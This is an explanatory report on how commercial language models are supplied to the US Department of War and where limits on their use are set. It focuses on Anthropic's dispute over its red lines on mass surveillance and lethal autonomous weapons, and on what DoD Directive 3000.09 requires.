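# Keeping military AI within agreed limits: contract enforcement and government operational control

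## How commercial AI reaches the military and where its limits are written

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence that private companies originally built for the general public. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text. They can answer questions, summarise documents, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. In the United States the customer is the Department of Defense (the Department), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its main suppliers are Anthropic (whose model is Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). "Supplier" here means the company that builds the model, whether it sells to the Department directly or through another firm.

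Some suppliers set red lines, which are military uses they refuse to permit. Anthropic's two red lines are mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without human oversight. People disagree about who should ensure that an agreed red line is kept. Some want the supplier to hold enforcement rights, which are legal powers to respond to a breach by ending the contract, suspending service or suing. Others would leave the matter to the government because it has operational control, meaning that it decides from day to day who uses the system, for what, with which settings, and who sees the records. Still others would rely on safeguards and staff provided by the supplier, or on statutes and outside inspection. All of these approaches need some form of verification, which means finding out whether the user is keeping the limit, based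 on evidence the user cannot simply withhold.

Much of this argument turns on practical details, such as whose computers the model runs on and which company signed which contract.

### From the supplier to the user

A supplier first trains its model in its own data centres. It can offer the military the model it sells to everyone else or train a special one. Anthropic trained a special model, "Claude Gov", which it describes in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the filing that opened one of its lawsuits against the Department. National security agencies told the company what they needed, so Claude Gov handles classified material better, knows more of the languages that matter to them and refuses fewer requests.

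An episode from 2025 shows the difference. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some prompts from agency staff. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in that same lawsuit.

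After training a model, the supplier delivers it to the Department or to a platform partner, a contractor or cloud provider through whose product the Department uses the model. The best-known partner is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System brings intelligence data together for military commands. An analyst who opens Maven is therefore using Palantir's software with another company's model inside it. Since 2024, such contractors have made Claude available on classified systems. The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) named several other routes, including an Army workspace that runs on a product called Ask Sage.

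Before each new Claude model is deployed, cloud providers and the Department check its security and run their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of humans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests and only responds to feedback and requests. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Department approved it for unclassified work.

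Approval has several parts. The company needs a facility clearance before its staff can support classified projects, and Anthropic's, at Top Secret level, took 18 months of vetting. The cloud service also needs authorization, through a government programme called FedRAMP and the Department's own scale of Impact Levels. In June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, the top grades for unclassified and "controlled unclassified" information. Data classified up to Secret requires Level 6, and the official responsible for a given network must sign an authorization before anything runs on it. These approvals all concern leaks, tampering and reliability, so a model can receive every one of them even if no one has settled what the Department may use it for.

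Daily use is split between unclassified and classified systems. On the unclassified side, the Department has a portal called GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It first offered Gemini. At the end of August, the Department added ChatGPT and Grok. It opened them to three million people, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The tools are still rather basic. One official said that twenty minutes with a private Claude subscription at home replaced four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

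Classified use is smaller but matters more for red lines, because targeting and intelligence work happen there and few outsiders can see it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis and modelling and simulation among Claude's uses across the national security agencies. By September 2026 the Department of War had replaced Claude in most of this work. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the move to other suppliers was complete and that the work on Maven had switched months earlier.

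### Who runs the model

Three arrangements recur in the American cases, and they leave the supplier with very different amounts of knowledge and power.

| Arrangement | Who runs what | What the supplier can see or change afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government runs a delivered model | The Department runs the model and whatever monitoring comes with it | No prompts; it cannot alter the model or switch it off | Claude Gov after installation |
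| The supplier runs safeguards in a government cloud | The Department uses the model; the supplier runs the filters and monitoring around it | Whatever its safeguards and cleared staff may see; it can update the safeguards | OpenAI's classified deployment, by OpenAI's account |
| A platform partner stands between | The partner builds the model into its own product | Whatever the partner passes on | Claude inside Palantir's products |

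A delivered model does not learn from use or drift over time, and the supplier cannot patch it. To change anything, the supplier must train a replacement and put it through testing again. The Department had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company has no access that would let it do so once it has handed the model over.

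In the second arrangement, the supplier stays involved after deployment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment, in which the models run in data centres and never on "edge" devices such as drones or vehicles. OpenAI operates the safeguards itself and embeds security-cleared employees, whom companies usually call forward-deployed engineers, in military units.

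A platform partner complicates the contracts as well as the technology. The supplier's terms bind the firm that signed them, which may be the partner and not the Department. In Claude's case, the Department's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's terms. When Michael complained in a March 2026 memorandum that Anthropic had questioned a permitted use, he cited terms in Anthropic's contract "with our Prime contractor". The supplier's limits reach the soldier only if each party in such a chain passes them on to the next.

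The arrangements can also be combined. Claude Gov was a delivered model that reached its users through partners, so Anthropic was two steps removed from those users.

### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, though the Department may spend less. The stated aim was to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, for a range of missions.

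A year later, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* made clearer what the four companies had promised. It draws on more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The agreements are closer to a research partnership than to a purchase of software licences. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", brief the Department on where their technology was heading, forecast the risks of future models and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. In return, the Department could share test data, plans, and briefings on its missions and threats.

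Prototype deals are commonly made as what American law calls an "other transaction", the term used in the Department's public notice of OpenAI's award. The name means that the agreement is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Ordinary procurement contracts fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets how agencies must hold competitions, what records companies must keep and which standard clauses a contract must contain, including those on disputes and termination. Most of that regulation does not apply to an other transaction, and the two sides write their own terms. If the prototype succeeds, the Department can go on to full production without a new competition, provided it held one at the start. Congress allowed this largely to attract technology companies that found defence contracting too slow and burdensome.

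This freedom lets a supplier negotiate red lines that no standard contract would offer. But fewer standard clauses apply to the agreement, so if the parties do not write down what happens after a breach, they may have little else to rely on.

Accounts differ on whether these agreements brought AI onto classified networks. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) credits the July 2025 contract with making Claude the first frontier model (the industry's term for the most capable models) approved for them. The dates in the court record better fit Anthropic's account, in which the partners came first. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department had used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. The July agreement was Anthropic's first direct agreement with the CDAO, and its purpose was to scope uses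 and eventually design a prototype.

### Six places for a limit

Suppose the Department and a supplier agree that nobody will use a model for mass surveillance of Americans. They could put that limit in the model itself, the software around it, the supplier's terms, the government contract, a military directive or a statute. Who writes the limit and who would learn of a breach are different in each case.

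Training is the deepest of these. The supplier's researchers decide what the model learns to refuse, and only they can change that, by training another model. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives examples in its ruling in a second Anthropic lawsuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains the model on a written "constitution" of principles and values.

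A customer can still ask for a more compliant model. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Department now says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The episode is good evidence that the Department wanted models that rarely refuse, but poor evidence of the final terms, because neither side had released the final text when the article appeared.

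When a limit trained into the model works, the user can tell because the model refuses, but when it fails, the model answers and nobody outside the conversation may ever find out. Training also can't prevent every misuse, because the model has only the prompt and any files that come with it. For example, a table of phone records looks much the same whether it lists foreign agents or Americans whom nobody had authority to monitor.

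Companies call the safeguards around a model its safety stack. These are the model's safety training, filters, monitoring and the people who review alerts. The parts outside the model include classifiers, which are programs that score prompts or answers for signs of a forbidden use and may block or report them. Whoever runs a classifier can adjust it without retraining the model. The first to learn of a breach will be whoever receives the classifier's alerts, which may not be the supplier. On the commercial Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over the safety stack in its own deployment.

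The usage policy comes next. It is the supplier's list of permitted and forbidden uses, which customers accept by contract. The supplier writes it and can offer different versions to different customers. Anthropic's general policy forbids uses such as designing weapons and surveilling people without their consent, which would rule out much military use. By January 2026, the version for the Department's platform partners allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had kept the two red lines throughout. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit": Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the Department did with the model. Anthropic would learn of a breach only if someone with access reported it.

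The D.C. Circuit stressed that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, while the California judge stressed that Anthropic could not enforce its policy. Both statements can be true because Claude's training leads it to refuse some requests, but Anthropic cannot access an installed copy to make the Department follow a particular clause.

The government contract is separate from the usage policy. Both sides negotiate it, and a change to its central terms normally needs both signatures. OpenAI and the Department, for instance, added language on domestic surveillance within days of signing in February 2026. A contract can repeat the supplier's red lines, or it can contain an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the Department use the model for any purpose the law allows. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that clause into the Department's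 AI contracts in January 2026. OpenAI's contract does some of both. It bars the independent direction of autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so those other documents determine what the limit covers. The parties are best placed to notice a breach. It is hard for the public even to read the limit, since the amendment that The Intercept obtained has a section headed "System Oversight" with every word blacked out.

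Military directives are the Department's internal instructions. The most relevant here is DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. OpenAI's contract cites the January 2023 version for the rule that such systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment. The Department wrote the directive and can change it without asking Congress or any supplier. The people who would notice a violation are mostly insiders, such as commanders, military lawyers and the inspector general. Executive orders are similar, except that the president signs them. One of them, Executive Order 12333, governs much of American intelligence collection.

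Statutes are the hardest to change, because Congress must amend them. The Constitution also applies, and its Fourth Amendment restricts searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 regulates certain kinds of spying, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the military for domestic law enforcement. Judges, congressional committees and inspectors general can all act on a violation, but if the programme is secret, they must first learn of it. Anthropic argues against relying on statutes alone, on the grounds that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could cheaply analyse data about millions of people. A lawful use can therefore still be what the company means by mass surveillance.

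This is why the all-lawful-uses clause became so contentious. Under such a clause, the limits on a model's use are those set by statutes, orders and directives. The Department writes the directives, and its own lawyers initially decide what all three mean.

### 2025 and 2026 in dates

The Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025 and signed the four prototype agreements in July. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give up its two red lines, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and OpenAI signed its classified deal the same day. In early March the Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a company endangers national security systems. The designation excludes Anthropic from certain contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In May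 the Department reached agreements with eight companies. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse judged that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

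## The case for limits in the supplier's contract

Anthropic's case starts from the claim that the company that trained a model knows best how it fails. On 15 January 2026, Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, that the limits Anthropic wanted came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He added that he was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the email in its August 2026 judgment. An appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion a month later, as Reuters reported, but the district court's account of the negotiations rests largely on emails the two men exchanged between December 2025 and March 2026 and on facts neither side contested.

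Anthropic then argues that today's models are too unreliable to run a weapon alone, and that AI allows a kind of surveillance Congress did not foresee. It concludes that the contract should rule out those two uses and leave every other decision to the military.

### Why these two uses

A language model draws its answers from a probability distribution instead of following fixed rules, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and some will be wrong but stated with confidence. Anthropic describes these faults in its complaint and says that it never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. An analyst who asks Claude to summarise a report can catch a mistake. When a weapon picks and attacks its own targets, nobody is there to catch a mistake, which could kill civilians or American troops.

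Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is practical rather than moral. In his February statement, Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He also said the Department had not accepted his offer to help make them more reliable. By this reasoning the limit is temporary, and Anthropic should drop it once models are good enough and proper oversight exists. Amodei did not say what error rate would be low enough or who would measure it. Because Anthropic never tested Claude as part of a weapon, its judgment rests on how such models fail in general, not on a measured failure rate. That is still a fair reason for caution, because the Department's own directive requires rigorous testing before it deploys such systems.

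Most of the argument about surveillance, by contrast, would hold even if Claude never made a mistake. Amodei gave the example of detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which agencies can buy without a warrant under current law. One such record reveals little, and until recently a person had to connect it to the others, which nobody could do for millions of people. A capable model can do it automatically for everyone in the data. Amodei argued that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. He noted that the intelligence agencies had acknowledged privacy concerns about buying such records, and that members of both parties in Congress opposed the practice. In the emails, he also raised a more practical worry, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

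Many groups and individuals have supported Anthropic in court. EFF, a digital rights group, and other organisations filed a brief backing Amodei's point about surveillance law. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from its case in the Washington appeals court, lists many more supporters, including the Cato Institute, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. But they filed in a case about the government's punishment of Anthropic, and one can oppose that punishment without believing that suppliers should write limits into military contracts.

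### What the military usage policy allowed

Anthropic's ordinary usage policy would rule out much routine military work, so the company wrote an addendum for government customers. It let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence they had collected lawfully. The platform partners' version also allowed offensive cyber operations (attacks on an opponent's computers) and some intelligence collection. Amodei listed operational planning among the Department's existing uses of Claude.

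The policy always included the two red lines. It once forbade other things too, which Anthropic's brief covers only with the phrase "among other things". According to the company, the Department did not object to any of these restrictions when it began using Claude Gov. The Department embedded the models in its operations and expanded their use.

The dispute began in September 2025, when the two sides were discussing Claude for the GenAI.mil portal and the Department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two red lines. According to ArcaMax, a news syndication site, Michael complained at a conference held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that a company had pushed for "dozens of restrictions". He did not name the company. If he meant Anthropic, he may have been describing the period before its concessions.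 The judge found that only the two red lines were still in dispute by the end.

Amodei also offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier. In his February statement, he promised that Claude would stay available on the terms Anthropic had proposed for as long as the move required. A supplier that could withdraw in the middle of a campaign would have a lot of bargaining power, and this offer gave up most of it.

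### What a clause does without technical enforcement

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted the two uses through both its contract terms and safeguards inside its models. But the company could neither watch nor block what the Department did with Claude, and in its own brief it called the usage policy "just a contractual limitation". Readers may reasonably ask what such a clause can achieve.

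Writing a limit into the contract helps settle in advance what both sides mean by it. If the limit exists only as an understanding between executives, each can remember it differently, and their successors may never have heard of it. A written clause remains when staff change, and drafting it makes both sides discuss the difficult cases while they still have time to argue about them.

A clause can also help someone inside the system object. Suppose a commander tells an analyst to load a city's phone-location records into Claude and pick out everyone who attended a protest. An analyst who objects can point to the terms that came with the software and refer the matter to a military lawyer or a contracting officer. Without the clause, the analyst would have to argue that the order is illegal, and that argument may fail if the agency bought the records on the open market. The clause does not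 make the order unlawful, and a determined commander might still get the analysis, but more people would have to approve it, and some might refuse. In Claude's case, the platform partners had agreed to the terms, so a partner's engineer would have firmer grounds for refusing than a soldier would.

Finally, a clause limiting use gives the supplier grounds to end the contract if the customer breaches it. Without such a clause, a supplier that learned from a newspaper that the customer was using its AI for mass surveillance could protest, but the customer would not have breached the contract.

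The Department's own conduct is some evidence that the contract's wording mattered. Anthropic had no way to check compliance, so officials who meant to ignore the limits could have left them in place. Instead they spent months trying to remove them. They may have objected purely on principle, as they said, but people rarely fight that hard over terms they expect to break.

### Should an unelected company decide?

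Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". President Trump said Anthropic wanted the Department to obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. Their objection is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive.

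Some of the Department's critics distrust the companies too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that agreements under which suppliers forecast the risks of their own models involve a conflict of interest. She called letting AI labs rule on life-and-death risks a "subversion of democratic processes". She proposed independent assessment, which would not leave the judgement to the Department either.

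Anthropic replies that it never asked to take part in military decisions. In a statement on 5 March 2026, it said its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The company would state the excluded uses before signing, and commanders would make all later decisions. In its brief, the company adds that the Department is free to choose another supplier, and that parties who cannot agree on terms should not work together. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic had offered a sentence disclaiming any right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

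I think this answers Hegseth's charge as far as fixed limits go.

The case for contract limits is less clear when the supplier can grant exceptions. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the two sides also gave starkly different accounts of a discussion about a hypothetical nuclear attack. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted an approval role, and the California judge found no evidence that it sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, granting exceptions by telephone would involve the supplier in operational decisions, which a flat ban would not. A supplier that wants to make the democratic argument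 should write its exceptions into the contract beforehand or have none.

The objection is also stronger against the red line on surveillance than against the one on weapons. A manufacturer that says its product is not fit for a weapon is drawing on its knowledge of the product, but one that refuses to support lawful surveillance is making a political judgment. Anthropic has said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Congress could have banned the purchase of Americans' data but has not, though the lack of a ban does not oblige any particular company to help.

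Such a refusal is compatible with democratic control because the government can buy elsewhere, but that freedom also weakens the protection. If another supplier will accept the work, Anthropic's clause keeps Claude out of a surveillance programme without preventing the programme. If every capable supplier insisted on the same clause, the public would be better protected, but a handful of companies would then be setting policy. The situation in early 2026 fell between these two cases. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Department's classified systems, so replacing it took months, but OpenAI signed its own classified deal on the day the president ordered agencies to drop Anthropic.

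### What counts as "fully autonomous"

Even people who accept both red lines may disagree about where they lie. Anthropic's own wording has varied. Its military policy prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", its complaint adds "without human oversight", and a spokesperson referred to "fully autonomous weapons" in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The clearest definition is in Amodei's February statement, which describes weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets.

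A drone that searches a district, chooses a person and fires with nobody watching clearly breaks the limits, while a program that suggests targets to an officer who studies each one before approving a strike clearly does not. Other cases are harder. If the officer has two hundred suggestions to approve in an hour, a human is still in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, but may not be exercising any judgment. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards require a human in that chain. If an operator sends out a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, and watches a screen with a button to recall them, the human is arguably still in the loop under Amodei's definition. A rule that required a person to approve each attack would forbid the swarm.

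Missile defence is harder still, because an incoming missile may leave no time for anyone to approve a response. Anthropic's complaint cites a February news report that the company would let the military use its systems for missile defence. That suggests a distinction between shooting down missiles and killing people. Michael rejected this distinction, writing in a message published in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) that the Department does not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. He called the proposed guardrails "just not workable".

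Human rights groups, by contrast, have criticised the definition as too narrow. Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026) explains that four organisations filed a brief in the California case supporting neither party. They argued that a limit on fully autonomous warfare overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". If officers approved the strikes, Anthropic's limit permitted that use, however many mistakes the list of targets contained.

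### What counts as "mass surveillance"

Each word here is ambiguous. "Americans" could mean only citizens, or everyone inside the country. "Surveillance" might cover only the collection of new data. Amodei's main example would then escape the ban, because the agency buys and analyses records that a broker has already collected. "Mass" is the most difficult of the three. If an agency searches the location records of ten million phones to find the six that were near a military base on two particular nights, it identifies only six suspects but examines ten million people's records to find them. Foreign intelligence raises a similar problem, because Anthropic allowed its analysis and foreigners' messages are often exchanged with Americans.

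Careful drafting can resolve much of the ambiguity in a contract's limits. The contract could define surveillance to include the analysis of purchased data, and it could count the people whose records are searched rather than the people the search identifies. It could also give examples of permitted and prohibited uses and name someone to decide doubtful cases. Such definitions will never cover everything, but neither do statutes, and the phrase "all lawful uses" is also ambiguous because lawyers disagree about what the law allows.

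The greater danger is that a definition will remove a limit the clause appears to set. Amodei pointed out to Michael that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to follow the law would not rule it out. He wrote that the Department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In an email of 15 February, which Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces in part, he worried that some of Anthropic's intent had got lost "in the back and forth on legal language".

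By 4 March the disagreement had shrunk to a few words. Michael wrote that morning that the two sides were "very close" and that he had managed to remove the word "unlawful" from the section on bulk collection. This was a real concession, because without that word the ban also covered bulk collection that is legal. In return, he asked to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". On a natural reading, "only as permitted under" would require an agency to find a law that allows what it plans to do, whereas "in accordance with" would require only that no law forbid it. For purchased data, which Congress has left largely unregulated, that difference could determine whether the clause limited anything.

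## The case for leaving limits to the government

In defending their preferred wording, the Department's negotiators were also defending the principle that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide what the armed forces do with AI, within limits the law already sets, because elected leaders answer for the use of force. A commander who orders an unlawful strike can face a court-martial, and a secretary of defense has to explain himself to Congress. An AI company faces neither, even if its usage policy kept a unit from doing something it needed to do. President Trump made the same argument in general terms in a June 2026 directive to the national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which traces public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process.

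Applying one body of law to every tool is also more practical, because it is easier to teach and enforce. By May 2026 the Department had agreements with eight companies. If each company brought its own list of forbidden uses, an analyst whose software draws on several models might work under several definitions of surveillance, and would need to know which model the software was using.

### The all-lawful-uses standard

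The Department of War (2026) made this view a purchasing rule in the strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. This includes contracts with platform partners, so a supplier could not keep its red lines by selling through another firm. The memorandum also requires the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

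Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, put the point more bluntly on 8 April, after the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it heard the case. He wrote on X that it was for the president and the Department, "not a tech company", to hold military authority and operational control. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Department referred a reporter to his post as its response. The court had denied a stay that Anthropic wanted, but Blanche described the ruling as a "stay" in the government's favour. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called that description botched.

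Taken literally, Blanche's request was for something the Department already had, since it ran Claude Gov itself. But the Department lacked the authority to set every limit on the model's use. Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, described the dispute more accurately in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she told the judges that Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto" on lawful uses.

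The June directive goes further than the January memorandum. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. On its face, this rules out a contractual right to suspend service after a breach if the supplier has the technical means to do so. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

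Suppliers can still refuse the work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute and accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier selling the military a system it depends on while reserving control over lawful uses. This position is coherent, but it depends heavily on the word "lawful", which the January memorandum does not define.

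Statutes and the Constitution are clearly binding limits on military AI, but it is less clear whether the Department's own directives are. An officer who breaks a directive can be punished, but the Department can waive or rewrite it and so permit the use it prohibited. Much of the Department's case therefore depends on how good its internal rules are and how hard they are to waive or change.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

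The Department of Defense's internal rule closest to Anthropic's red line on weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that hunts for tanks across a valley fits this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, such as a missile that homes in on a tank a soldier chose.

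For most autonomous weapons the process runs as follows:

1. A military service designs the weapon so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
2. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will break off or consult the operator if it cannot.
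3. The service tests the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and looks for behaviour nobody anticipated.
4. Before troops receive the weapon, there is a second senior review, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The reviewers verify the testing and the operators' training, and confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
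5. The service monitors the weapon in use and tests it again after changes. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, it needs both approvals again.

Government control is much more thorough than a limit set by an AI supplier. It also covers the whole weapon, including the sensors and the operator's screen, whereas the supplier knows only its model.

The Department's directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts certain autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as incoming missiles, not at people. Michael had told Anthropic that the Department does not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones, but the directive uses that distinction to determine which weapons need senior review.

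### What the directive does not forbid

The directive does not ban any weapon. When the Department released the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes the same point about US policy generally and adds that many news reports have got this wrong.

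The phrase about human judgment is open to interpretation. A 2018 government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and kinds of warfare. A commander can also exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding beforehand where to release a swarm of drones, for how long and against what, and then letting the drones choose their targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the 2023 text does not require this, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that work without a human operator in the loop.

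The directive excludes some systems, including cyber weapons, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for language models. A model that sorts intelligence and suggests targets inside Maven is ordinarily software for analysts rather than a weapon system, so it would not go through the five steps above. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Department should close this gap by treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

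Any of the reviewing officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". That waiver does not cover the testing rules, but the January memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute, and it lists testing among the "blockers" to clear away. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". Michael runs the board as under secretary for research and engineering. The same post makes him one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, so he is responsible for both scrutinising these weapons and removing what slows them down.

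Congress hears about some of this. The secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the Department has approved and deployed. A law passed for fiscal year 2026 also requires notice of any waiver issued under the directive. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none of these duties requires the Department to report a breach. The public learns far less. In 2023, Breaking Defense was still trying to establish whether any weapon had ever gone through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

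Critics of the all-lawful-uses standard point out that no US statute bans autonomous weapons. If the Department follows or waives its own procedure, it can let a language model choose whom to kill without breaking the contract's promise of lawful use.

The Department has two good replies. The law of war applies to every weapon and requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so using a model that cannot do this reliably could be unlawful even if the directive permits it. Commanders also have reason to want reliable weapons, since an unreliable one may fire on their own troops. Horowitz, who has left government, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a new version of the directive because he trusts the military to put reliability first. But he still wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about using force.

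A military's self-interest guards against some failures better than others. An army that keeps losing soldiers to its own drones will stop using them, but it may tolerate more errors when the victims are foreign civilians. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) tried to link such errors to American interests. He warned that accidents with autonomous weapons could lead allies to withdraw American access to bases and airspace, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing one.

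Gallego wrote because the directive was about to change. NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to issue an update, and ordered a review every year after that. In August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text. Annual review is sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but it means that a contract relying on the directive depends on a text the Department expects to keep rewriting.

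### Legal review of weapons and targets

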